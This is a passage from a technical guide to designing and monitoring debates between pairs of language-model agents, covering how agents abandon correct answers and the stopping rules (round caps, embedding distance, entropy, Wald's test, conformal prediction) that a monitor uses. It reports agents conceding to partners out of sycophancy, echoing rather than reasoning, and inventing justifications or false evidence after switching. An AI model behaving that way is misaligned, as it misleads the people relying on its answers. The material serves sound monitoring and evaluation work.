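| Qwen and Llama | MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 65.8% | 45% |
| Two Qwen | Common sense | 85.5% | 83.6% | 18% |
| Two Llama | Common sense | 85.0% | 83.7% | 14% |
| Qwen and Llama | Common sense | 85.5% | 81.0% | 20% |

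These pairs rarely agreed on the right answer when only one agent had it at first. If a randomly chosen agent had given way each time, the last column would read 50%. The figures don't prove that right agents gave way more often than wrong ones, because the remaining cases include pairs that kept disagreeing as well as pairs that settled on a wrong answer.

Yao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score how far each agent echoed its partner instead of reasoning independently. Across the common-sense debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during a disagreement. Part of that correlation probably comes from the scoring itself, which treated changing a response to match a partner's as a sign of echoing.

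The researchers also gave the agents personas on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two peacemakers usually did worst. Qwen paired with Llama reached its best common-sense result, 82.1%, when both were troublemakers, while the best settings in other debates often mixed the two kinds of persona. Asking the critic to be tougher may limit the loss of accuracy, but none of the 81 persona combinations for Qwen and Llama matched the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone.

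The problem also occurs outside quiz questions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that collective biases emerged when models debated investment recommendations or judged other models' answers.

These rates probably overstate how readily current models give up right answers, since most of the models tested were small and all are now old. The GPT-5.4-mini panels, for example, changed almost no right answers to wrong ones on MMLU-Pro. But agreement is still a poor guide to accuracy, since Shu's panels were nearly unanimous but no more accurate.

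### The case for debate

Those GPT-5.4-mini debates are also some of the better evidence that debate can help. Debate corrected ten of the panels' majority answers and spoiled one, so it improved on the initial vote. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. However, the result covers only one hand-picked model.

Older studies report larger gains from debate but often compare it with a single answer. In Estornell and Liu's tests, six copies of one model debated for ten rounds, and accuracy rose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% to 88%. But six agents have six chances to find the right answer, and without a vote on their first answers for comparison, we can't tell how much the discussion added.

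The program that extracts the answers can also create an apparent gain from debate. Choi and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths problems. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0%. With their own method, which used a required answer format and a matching parser, voting won 94.0% to 88.7%. Debate seems to have helped the agents present their answers in a form the older program could read. A fixed answer field avoids most of this problem.

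Diverse models have an advantage when they make different mistakes. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, debate raised the MMLU score of the team with one copy of each model by 5.6 points to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. A designer with one clearly stronger model should therefore compare the pair with that model alone, not just with the average of the two. Du and colleagues' pairing of ChatGPT with Bard did beat both models alone, but the test included too few problems to be conclusive.

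An exchange helps most when each agent knows something the other doesn't. In the rehearsal-room test, an agent working alone could rule out all but three rooms, so its guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. If both agents state their reasons for ruling rooms out, only one room is left. The agents therefore need to share the facts that only they know, not just their conclusions. The voice models often failed to share those facts.

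In Yao and colleagues' experiments, adding a Qwen3-32B judge to choose between the debaters' answers on MMLU-Pro also raised accuracy, from 66.6% to 71.1% for two Qwen agents and from 65.8% to 72.3% for the mixed pair. But when only one agent had started with the right answer, the judge chose correctly in just 54% and 58% of cases, little better than chance. Much of the benefit may have come from forcing a choice when the agents would otherwise have stayed split.

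### Signals for the monitor

*Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* argues for evaluating a debate's process as well as its outcome, because rewarding consensus makes matters worse when the agents agree out of sycophancy or because one dominates the other. The log contains most of what a monitor needs to evaluate the process.

The monitor should first check what each agent answered before the exchange. If both agents gave the current answer independently, their agreement deserves the most weight. If one agent switched to the other's answer, the monitor should treat the agreement as a concession and look for the reason. If neither agent started with the current answer, they may have found something new or made a new mistake together, so the monitor should check the step that introduced it.

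The direction of the change matters because some agents concede far more readily than others. Suppose the writer and critic disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be right. If the critic concedes 80% of the time when the writer is right and 20% of the time when the writer is wrong, then after a concession the writer is right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. If those rates are instead 90% and 85%, the probability is only 51%, so the concession is almost no evidence that the writer is right. The designer can estimate these rates from tasks with known answers. Each model needs separate estimates in each role, because Ko and Geiping found that influence between two models is often lopsided.

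Next, the monitor should check whether a new reason came before the agent changed its answer. This is fairly simple with the claim list, because the program can look for a claim that entered the log after the agent's previous answer and that the new answer depends on. In the tank problem, "1 cubic metre is 1,000 litres" would justify a move from 7.5 to 75 minutes, but "I agree with your careful analysis" would not. An agent may also invent a justification after deciding to switch, so a reason that first appears in the same message as the new answer deserves less weight than one its partner had already given. A new reason can also be false, as with the invented report on school fights, so it still needs an external check.

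Finally, the monitor can have the task solved by a fresh instance, a new copy of a model that has seen neither the exchange nor the proposed answer. If the monitor instead shows it the agreed answer and asks for an opinion, it may simply conform. Asking a judge how strongly the agents agree doesn't replace this check. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tested such a judge on MMLU, and it could not distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

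In the pair whose second agent copies half the time, 78% of agreed answers are right. The next table shows how that figure changes when a fresh instance, also right 70% of the time, answers the same question.

| Fresh instance | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent of the pair's | 96% | 55% |
| It shares the pair's answer half the time and is otherwise independent | 85% | 55% |

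The second row is closer to what happens when the fresh instance is a copy of the same model, so a different model of similar ability is usually the better choice. Its agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right, though it takes one extra call. If it disagrees, the monitor should compare the two derivations, find the first claim on which they differ, and check that claim. It shouldn't send the new answer back to the pair as another opinion, because the agents may adopt it as readily as they adopted each other's.

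## Stopping when the answer no longer changes

Once a pair has converged, further rounds use more tokens and can still change a right answer to a wrong one. Most stopping rules therefore end the exchange at some sign that it has settled, whether the answer is 75 minutes for the tank or 7.5.

### The hard cap

Every pair needs a hard cap that ends the exchange after a fixed number of rounds, because every other stopping rule depends on an event that may never happen. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves that a loop between a writer and a critic always ends, but the proof depends entirely on a cap that no setting can turn off. An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts must settle on a single answer because each round brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because nobody has shown that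 language models behave this way.

The cap on rounds applies regardless of what the agents write. If it is six, a pair that settles an easy question in round 1 still runs five more rounds, and these use the most tokens because the prompts grow with every round. A pair that discovers its mistake in round 6 has no rounds left to correct it.

Ferreira and colleagues found no gain in accuracy after the second round of debate, so two or three rounds is a sensible first cap for a question with a short answer. The designer can raise the cap if recorded exchanges show that answers still improve in later rounds.

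### When an agent says the work is done

Many harnesses, including those of CAMEL and *Self-Refine*, also let an agent end the exchange with a fixed signal. This signal is easy to detect, but the agent can send it too early or not at all.

In the tank problem, the critic approves a wrong answer after two rounds. The opposite happened in Shrivastava's main test, where the critic could end the loop by starting its feedback with "APPROVED". Over 60 questions, the loop ran for an average of 6.0 rounds under a cap of six, so the rule saved nothing. An agent told to find faults can nearly always find something to criticise, but the critic may also have been satisfied more often than this result suggests, because the program recognised approval only when the message began with that exact word.

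An agent's signal that the work is finished is better treated as a request for the monitor to check the answer. The monitor then runs the checklist and any external check, and ends the exchange only if the answer passes.

### Measuring the change between drafts

Shrivastava's main alternative to the cap uses the embedding distance between each of the writer's drafts and the one before:

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(**e**ₜ, **e**ₜ₋₁)

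The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The number of rounds required is called the patience, and setting it above one prevents a single small revision from ending the loop by chance. Shrivastava chose both values using 20 questions that were not part of the main test.

The paper traces the rule on the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", to which the reference answer is no:

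| Round | Words in the draft | Distance | Quality score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 | Continue |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 | Continue (first small change) |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 | Stop (second small change) |

Stopping here saves two of the six rounds. In this trace, though, the distance is a poor guide to quality. The draft that the rule returned scored slightly lower than the previous one, and a later draft scored 0.66. Between rounds 3 and 4, the writer added 52 words to its answer to a yes-or-no question, but the embedding barely changed.

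Changing 75 to 7.5 barely changes a text's embedding, so a pair that alternates between the two figures could look converged. The harness should require an unchanged answer field as well as a small distance between successive embeddings. Checking the answer field alone may be enough for a question with a short answer, while the distance is more useful for reports and other long texts.

### What the 60-question test found

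The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires facts from more than one article. Both agents received about four passages per question, some relevant and some not. The writer, the critic and the judge were all Llama-3.1-8B. Shrivastava recorded six rounds for each question and applied every rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules don't come from new random samples.

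| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| Distance between drafts | 3.92 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Full rule, with a judge scoring every round | 2.40 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Highest-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | 0.785 |

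The distance rule used 38% fewer tokens than running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality, though the scores were too noisy to rule out a drop of 0.02.

A cap of three rounds saved even more and scored about the same. One round did at least as well as six, although its lead of 0.030 could easily be chance. The distance rule could not have stopped that early, because it needs two distances, and therefore three drafts. A designer should compare any adaptive rule with a short fixed cap, since a long one is easy to beat.

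The full rule added the critic's approval and a judge that scored every draft, and stopped when the score no longer rose. It used fewer rounds but more than twice the tokens. The table implies that the judge used nearly 9,000 tokens per round, about five times as many as the writer and critic together. This is another reason to call a judge only when the answer changes.

These results come from a single author's study with a small model, and the judge was no stronger than the agents it scored. The quality score combined four measures, such as whether the passages supported the draft and whether the draft addressed the question. It didn't directly test accuracy, and two of the measures were mainly about the quality of the passages. The pair also had little reason to iterate, because one draft with the right passages could often answer the questions. More rounds might help with longer writing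 tasks.

The threshold probably won't transfer to another pair. About 80% of the 300 distances in the test were below 0.06, so the rule treated most revisions as small. The distances fell on average, but they fell at every step in only about 5% of the exchanges. A different embedding model or kind of text would produce a different range of distances, so the designer has to choose the threshold from recorded exchanges of the same pair.

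### The gap to the best round

Choosing the highest-scoring draft in hindsight raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. Shrivastava concludes that stopping early is easy but identifying the best round remains an open problem.

The gap between the highest-scoring draft and the last one is probably smaller than it looks. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied only by random error, with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still exceed the last by about 0.11 on average. The very small p-value reported for the gap doesn't rule out random error, because the highest score can never be lower than the last. The gap would be more convincing if a second judge rescored the drafts and also preferred the ones that the first judge picked.

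Stopping at the right time and returning the right answer are separate problems. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) tested a trained controller that decided both when to stop a debate and which answer to return. The gains were smaller or inconsistent when the controller decided only when to stop and a vote or an ordinary judge chose the answer. A harness that keeps every draft can at least return an earlier one when the last is worse.

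### Plateaus in the agents' probabilities

An answer field shows only which option an agent prefers. If agents also state how probable they consider each option, the monitor can track smaller changes. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, built a controller for two agents that uses such probabilities. It measures how uncertain the pair is and how far the agents disagree, and checks whether both measures have leveled off.

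Entropy measures the uncertainty. For probabilities *p*ᵢ over *K* options,

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest, at log *K*, when all options are equally likely. The controller averages the two agents' probabilities into a single distribution *m*, giving more weight to the agent whose arguments a judge rates higher. The progress made in a round is the fall in entropy as a share of the maximum:

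*I*ₜ = max(0, *H*(*m*ₜ₋₁) − *H*(*m*ₜ)) / log *K*

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the disagreement. With equal weights, it is the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies:

*D* = *H*(*m*) − ½ [*H*(*p*_A) + *H*(*p*_B)]

If the agents state the same probabilities, both terms are equal and *D* is zero. Suppose agent A first gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and agent B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. After an exchange, A moves to 0.8 and 0.2, and B moves to 0.7 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the calculation is:

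| Round | Average of A and B | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.6881 | 0.4127 | 0.2754 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5623 | 0.5556 | 0.0067 |

The agents now almost agree, but the pair still gives the second option a probability of 25%, and Agent A is less sure than before. Entropy has fallen by 0.1258 nats, or 18% of its maximum. These numbers don't depend on which option is right.

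Chang and Chang treat a divergence above 0.3 as substantial disagreement and one below 0.1 as near-consensus. They use base-2 logarithms, so a value in nats must be divided by 0.693 to be compared with these thresholds. In bits, the example's divergence falls from 0.397 to 0.010. Without the conversion, the first value would be below 0.3, wrongly suggesting less than substantial disagreement.

Divergence can be low without having reached a plateau. The paper's simpler version of the rule requires the divergence to change by less than 0.05 for two rounds in a row, with a similar test for entropy at 0.02, smoothed over three rounds. In the example, rounds 3 and 4 would both have to bring little change, so the pair couldn't stop before round 4.

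### Problems with the plateau rule

The published cases don't seem to follow the rule of stopping after two rounds in which divergence changes by less than 0.05. In one, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro diagnosed dengue fever as their divergence fell from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02. The controller stopped the exchange after round 3, even though the last change, 0.35, was the largest. In a hepatitis case with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the values were 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03, so only the last change was below 0.05. Both exchanges ended when the agents had nearly agreed.

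The first dengue reading, 0.56, is also hard to explain. GPT-4o proposed dengue, chikungunya and Zika, while Gemini proposed a viral infection, an autoimmune disease and a bacterial infection. These lists have no option in common, so the divergence should be close to its maximum of 1. Yet dengue is a viral infection, so the diagnoses were partly compatible. The measure makes sense only if both agents assign probabilities to the same fixed list of options and no option includes another.

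More seriously, the formula for progress counts a rise in entropy as zero, so the rule can't distinguish it from no change. Suppose both agents are 95% sure the answer is 7.5 minutes, then drop to 60% when the critic notices the unit conversion. This may be the most useful round of the exchange, but the formula would count it towards a plateau. Using the size of the change in either direction avoids the problem.

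The controller also influences the disagreement it measures. It first tells the agents to challenge each other aggressively and later to build on their agreements. Agreement depends heavily on the tone of the instructions, so some of the fall in divergence may come from the prompts. A monitor that stops on low divergence should keep the wording of its prompts constant, or at least not count a fall that follows a request to cooperate.

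Chang and Chang add a condition meant to catch forced agreement. The evidence the two agents cite must overlap by at least 0.30, where overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. But the condition is easy to meet. In the tank problem, the agents may cite the same tank volume and pump rate but use different conversions. They then share two of four distinct claims, an overlap of 0.50, even though they disagree on the conversion, which is the only claim that matters.

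In the clinical test of 1,500 cases, the full system reached 77.8% accuracy in 2.7 rounds, compared with 74.1% in 3.3 rounds for a debate with a fixed tone. The main ablations remove the schedule of instructions, the evidence filter and the weights one at a time, but not the stopping rule, so its share of the gain is unknown.

An agent generates its stated probability as text, so it may write 95% for answers that are right far less often. Sampling each agent several times and counting its answers would give a better-grounded estimate but take much more computation. *GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates uncertainty from the model's token probabilities where the software provides them, and otherwise from expressions of doubt in the text. Its debates end when uncertainty is low, when uncertainty has stopped changing, or when they reach a round limit. Uncertainty can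 also stop changing because the agents are stuck and still unsure, so the monitor shouldn't report every such stop as success.

### Stability over many questions

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a whole set of debates has settled. In their experiments, seven copies of a model debated questions such as which of two responses was better. After each round, the researchers counted how many copies answered each question correctly.

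Hu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, all seven judges have the same chance of being right on a given question, but that chance varies between questions, whereas a binomial distribution would keep it fixed. With two distributions, one can represent questions on which most judges succeed and the other those on which most fail.

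The program compares two rounds using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For every success rate from 0 to 1, it calculates the share of cases at or below that rate in each round's fitted model. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The debate stops when the statistic stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The second round matters because in one test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the statistic fell below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and settled only from round 6.

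Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, this test stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, with accuracy 0 to 1.03 points lower than after all ten. Compared with a fixed three-round debate, the test gained only 0.1 to 0.6 points for Gemini and needed more rounds on most datasets, which again favours a short cap on rounds.

The counts also show that, on one benchmark, the judges had settled by round 2 into being all correct or all wrong on most questions. With Llama-3.1-8B on another benchmark, accuracy was 73.7% with early stopping and 74.0% after ten rounds, but a simple majority vote without debate had reached 81.8%. A rule that compares only late rounds with one another can't detect this loss of accuracy.

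The test can't run inside a live exchange, because counting right answers requires an answer key and many questions. It also suits a panel better than a pair. The mixture has five adjustable values, and seven judges give enough possible counts of right answers, from zero to seven, to fit them. Two agents can give only zero, one or two right answers per question. The shares of questions with each count must add up to one, so the data provide only two independent values, and many different mixtures fit them equally well.

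A designer can also use the idea offline, with a simpler calculation that finds the share of questions in recorded exchanges with known answers on which both agents, one agent or neither is right after each round. Once these shares stop changing, later rounds are unnecessary and the designer can lower the cap on rounds. The shares also stop changing when one agent always adopts the other's answer, so stable shares don't mean that the exchange helped.

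### A stability rule for two rival answers

A different rule can track a single dispute between two answers. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it when two agents label the same name in a text differently, such as when one calls "Amazon" an organisation and the other a person. The agents attack each other's evidence, and a separate model scores the attacks.

Each label has a Beta distribution, which represents how credible the label is and how certain that estimate is. The parameter α is the label's accumulated support and β is its accumulated refutation, so its average credibility is α / (α + β). The debate stops if one label is very probably more credible than the other, or if both distributions barely change between rounds. If neither happens before the round limit, the scoring model chooses the label.

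The condition on movement will probably be met eventually even if the agents never resolve their dispute, because the same amount of new evidence moves the distribution less as the total grows. In a tied dispute, for example, each label might gain 0.5 of support and 0.5 of refutation per round. The paper measures movement by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance is about 0.014 when α and β both rise from 1 to 1.5, but about 0.0006 when both rise from 5 to 5.5, even though the labels are still exactly tied. If the exchange stops because movement is low, the monitor should treat the dispute as unresolved unless one label also has a clear lead.

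### Choosing rules for a pair

| Rule | What it requires | Use with a live pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | A round counter | Always |
| An agent's "done" signal | A fixed marker | To start the checks, not to end the exchange |
| Unchanged answer and claims | The fixed fields | First choice for short answers |
| Distance between drafts | An embedding model and a threshold set for the pair | For long answers, alongside the answer field |
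| Entropy and divergence | Probabilities over a fixed list of options | When the agents' probabilities have proved reliable |
| Beta distributions for two rivals | An independent evidence scorer | For a dispute between exactly two answers |
| Beta-Binomial stability | Many questions, an answer key and preferably a panel | Not live, but a simpler version can help to set the cap |

For most pairs, a good starting point is to cap the exchange at three rounds and stop earlier if a full round brings no new answer, claim or objection. Requiring two such rounds would rarely let the exchange end before the cap. For a long text, which may need a higher cap, requiring two makes more sense.

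The harness should record which rule ended the exchange and return it with the answer. Morandi, for example, marks a result as "best-effort" when the debate reaches the cap without a decision. An answer that was still changing at the cap needs closer checking than one that had settled, and a stalled dispute may need a human to resolve it. These rules have no stated error rate, so the label doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right.

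## Stopping with a stated error rate

Sequential tests let a designer choose an error rate in advance and end the exchange as soon as the evidence is strong enough to meet it. Statisticians developed them for settings such as factory inspection, where each extra observation costs money, as each extra round of an exchange does. Depending on how the designer calibrates the test, the error rate may apply to whether the answer is right or only to whether the agents agree.

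### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, chooses between two hypotheses as observations arrive one at a time. Suppose a batch of parts is either good, with 5% defective, or bad, with 20% defective. A defective part is four times as likely in a bad batch as in a good one (0.20 / 0.05), and a sound part is 0.84 times as likely (0.80 / 0.95). The inspector multiplies these ratios as the parts come in, rejects the batch if the product reaches 19, and accepts it if the product falls to 1/19. Three defective parts at the start are enough to reject the batch, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Accepting it takes at least 18 sound parts.

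The limits depend on the error rates that the inspector will tolerate. If α is the probability of rejecting a good batch and β the probability of accepting a bad one, the limits are (1 − β) / α and β / (1 − α). When both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

The upper limit works because every sequence of parts that leads to rejection is at least 19 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one. These sequences have a total probability of at most 1 in a bad batch, so the probability of rejecting a good batch is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, and since log 19 = 2.94, the limits become +2.94 and −2.94.

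### Using the test on a judge's score

Morandi applies Wald's test to debates between language models. After each round, a judge reads the agents' latest positions and scores their consensus from 0 to 1. The test uses these scores to weigh the hypothesis that the agents have converged against the hypothesis that they haven't and need another round. If the running total of evidence reaches the upper boundary, the harness stops and returns the answer. If it reaches the lower boundary, the harness stops and reports lasting disagreement, which the monitor can pass to a stronger model or a human. If the total reaches neither boundary, the exchange ends after eight rounds. This cap can't add false declarations of convergence, but an answer returned at the cap has no stated error rate.

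The test needs the probability of each score under each hypothesis, and Morandi models these with Beta distributions. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has the density

*f*(*s*) = *s*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *s*)^(*b* − 1) / B(*a*, *b*)

where B(*a*, *b*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The designer can fit the distribution to recorded scores with mean μ and variance *v* by setting *a* + *b* = μ(1 − μ) / *v* − 1 and *a* = μ(*a* + *b*). For example, if the scores of converged exchanges have a mean of 0.667 and a variance of 0.0222, then *a* + *b* is 9 and the distribution is Beta(6, 3).

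Suppose exchanges that haven't converged follow Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is then

−0.577 + 2.5 log *s* − 3 log(1 − *s*)

An exchange that scores 0.60 and then 0.70 gives these values:

| Round | Score | Density if converged | Density if not | Ratio | Log of ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
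| 2 | 0.70 | 2.54 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 2.143 | 3.038 |

The total passes 2.94 in round two, so the harness stops and declares convergence. A first score above about 0.76 would have produced the same result in round one, and one below about 0.27 would have ended the exchange with a report of disagreement. A score of 0.52 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it leaves the total unchanged. Morandi's worked example puts this neutral point at about 0.55 and lists 3.50 as the value for a score of 0.78, where the formula gives 3.34. Neither error changes the example's decisions, but a designer should recompute the values before using them.

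When the agents have converged, each round adds an average of 1.99 to the total. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how easily the judge's scores separate the hypotheses. In Morandi's simulation with these distributions, the test took 2.38 rounds on average. If the divergence were near zero, the total would have no clear trend and most exchanges would continue until they reached the cap.

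The same simulation included a plateau rule that stopped when the score changed by no more than 0.05. This rule did no better than chance at distinguishing the hypotheses. However, the simulation drew every score independently from the distributions that Wald's test assumes, so the comparison favoured the test.

### What the 5% refers to

If both agents in the tank problem settle on 7.5 minutes, the judge will probably give a score close to 1, and the test will correctly declare convergence. A test calibrated on convergence has no stated error rate for the answer itself.

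The designer can make the test about accuracy by fitting one distribution to recorded exchanges that ended with the right answer and the other to those that ended with a wrong one. Morandi did this in the tests with real models. The 5% is then the share of exchanges heading for a wrong answer that the test still approves.

The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the pair is right, as well as on the test's two error rates. Suppose the test rejects 5% of right answers and approves 5% of wrong ones, and 70% of exchanges end with the right answer. The test then approves right answers in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of all exchanges and wrong answers in 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%, so about 2% of approved answers are wrong. If only 20% of exchanges end with the right answer, the same test approves right answers in 19% of exchanges and wrong answers in 4%, so about 17% of approved answers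 are wrong.

### Results on GSM8K and MMLU

Morandi had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 200 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. A few answers could not be scored, so some rows cover slightly fewer than 200 questions.

| Benchmark | Procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
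|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Single-round vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five-round debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Single-round vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five-round debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test stopped 98% of the debates after one round and used about a quarter of the calls that five rounds needed. Accuracy fell by two points, which is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The first round took three agent calls and one judge call, so for most questions the procedure amounted to the single-round vote plus a judge.

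On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates ran to the cap. In the calibration data, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the agents ended on a wrong answer and 0.93 when they ended on the right one, so the scores were no guide to accuracy. Morandi treats this as the test working properly, because it did not stop debates early based on a worthless signal. That is fair, but running to the cap took 32 calls per question. The problem was already visible in the calibration data, so a designer who sees such an overlap should leave the test out and use a short cap.

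On both benchmarks, the single-round vote was at least as accurate as five rounds of debate. The rounds that the test saved on GSM8K were therefore unnecessary, and the vote used even less compute. The test could help more on tasks where some questions need several rounds, but these two benchmarks were too easy for the agents to show whether it would work there.

### Calibrating the judge

The calibration used only 40 questions per benchmark. At the accuracy in the table, 40 MMLU questions would produce two or three wrong answers, and 40 GSM8K questions at most one. The distribution for wrong answers on GSM8K was therefore probably fitted to very few debates, although each debate supplies several scores.

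That distribution can also lead the formula to approve an answer after almost complete disagreement. For GSM8K, Morandi fitted Beta(13.21, 21.25) to the wrong answers and Beta(0.55, 0.10) to the right ones. With these parameters, a first score above about 0.67 stops the debate and approves the answer, as it should, but so does a first score below about 0.13. The distribution for right answers rises steeply near zero as well as near one, so the formula treats a very low score as strong evidence of a right answer. A score of 0.05 would add about 13.5 to the total, more than four times the amount needed for approval.

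Comparing the parameters of the two distributions catches this. The log ratio rises with the score over the whole range if the distribution for right answers has the larger *a* and the smaller *b*. Beta(6, 3) for right answers and Beta(3.5, 6) for wrong answers pass this check, but the GSM8K pair fails because 0.55 is less than 13.21. Morandi rejected a more flexible type of curve partly because its ratio might not rise steadily, but the fitted Beta distributions have the same fault.

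Morandi recommends calibrating on 50 to 100 debates from the same kind of task. If the test is meant to control wrong answers, the designer should count only the wrong exchanges toward that number. A pair that is right 94% of the time must answer about 830 questions to produce 50 wrong answers. The judge's model and prompt must stay the same throughout.

### When one round depends on the last

Adding up the log ratios assumes that every score is new evidence. But the agents have read each other's earlier messages, and the judge may be scoring almost the same positions again. Suppose nothing changes between rounds one and two, and the judge gives 0.66 in both. Each score adds 1.62, so the total reaches 3.24, which is enough to meet the test's threshold for convergence. If the second score merely repeats the first, the evidence favours convergence by only 5 to 1, not the 26 to 1 that the total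 implies.

In the extreme case, the judge would repeat its first score in every round. With the distributions from the worked example and a cap of eight rounds, the test would then declare convergence in about 12% of the exchanges that hadn't converged.

Morandi simulated milder dependence by raising the correlation between consecutive scores from 0 to 0.6. The rate of false convergence rose from 1.5% to 6.5%, and the rate of false disagreement rose from 1.7% to 7.2%. Both rates start well below 5% because the total usually jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it. Morandi considers a correlation between 0.2 and 0.5 plausible for real debates, but this is an assumption. The correlation would probably be higher for a pair that has begun to repeat itself.

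*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by calculating one ratio for the whole sequence of scores. The method is designed for single agents that work through a task step by step while a verifier scores each step. For each step, a simple classifier learns from recorded runs to estimate the probability of failure from all the scores so far. The program converts this probability into a ratio that grows as a run looks more like the failed ones. If the second score always repeats the first, the classifier can learn to ignore the second.

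The program sets the alarm threshold using recorded runs that succeeded. It finds the highest value the ratio reached in each run, then chooses a threshold that no more than 5% of successful runs should ever exceed. Because the highest value covers every step, the 5% limit holds however often the monitor checks the ratio. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent of each other and similar to those monitored later.

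This threshold could still be too low if the recorded runs were unusual. To keep the chance of that below 5%, the designer needs at least 59 successful runs, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better than the raw verifier scores did. On one dataset, ending runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

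E-valuator limits how often the monitor abandons a run that would have succeeded. A designer who worries more about approving wrong answers can swap the two hypotheses, but then the 59 runs have to be failures. If the pair is right 94% of the time, collecting 59 failures takes about 1,000 recorded exchanges.

Independent answers are easier to obtain without an exchange. If a harness samples one model repeatedly with the same prompt, no answer influences the next. In this setting, *CITE* (2026) controls the error rate whenever sampling stops, and *BARS* (2026) also allows the procedure to refuse to answer. But these methods identify the model's most frequent answer, which can be wrong.

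### Keeping several candidate answers

Another approach fixes the round in advance and determines which answers are still plausible at that point. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide how many candidates to keep. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the harness averages these across agents.

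To calibrate, the program computes one minus the probability that the agents gave to the right answer for each recorded question. With 199 recorded questions and a 5% error rate, it sorts these values and takes the 190th smallest, since (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. If this value is 0.80, then on a new question the monitor keeps every option with an average probability of at least 20%. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a human chooses among them, and if none remain, a human reviews the whole question.

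At that round, the right answer will be among the candidates for at least 95% of questions, provided the new questions resemble the recorded ones. This holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are badly calibrated. In the tank problem, if the agents gave 75 minutes a probability of 60% and 7.5 minutes a probability of 35%, both answers would remain candidates and the system would bring in a human. If they gave 7.5 minutes a probability of 95%, it would be the only candidate and the system would act on it. The 95% guarantee applies across all questions, so the error rate could exceed 5% among those with only one candidate left.

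The researchers tested debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. In 586 cases, the agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Conformal prediction left more than one candidate answer in 81.9% of these cases, so they would have gone to a human. Simple thresholds on probability or entropy caught about as many, but they don't provide conformal prediction's shortlist of answers or its guarantee on the error rate.

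The guarantee doesn't cover a monitor that checks the candidates after every round and stops the first time only one remains. In each round, the right answer may be missing for up to 5% of questions. These may be different questions each time, so over four rounds as many as 20% could be affected. The designer could limit the total to 5% by setting the error rate to 1.25% per round, but the monitor would then keep more candidates and call on humans more often.

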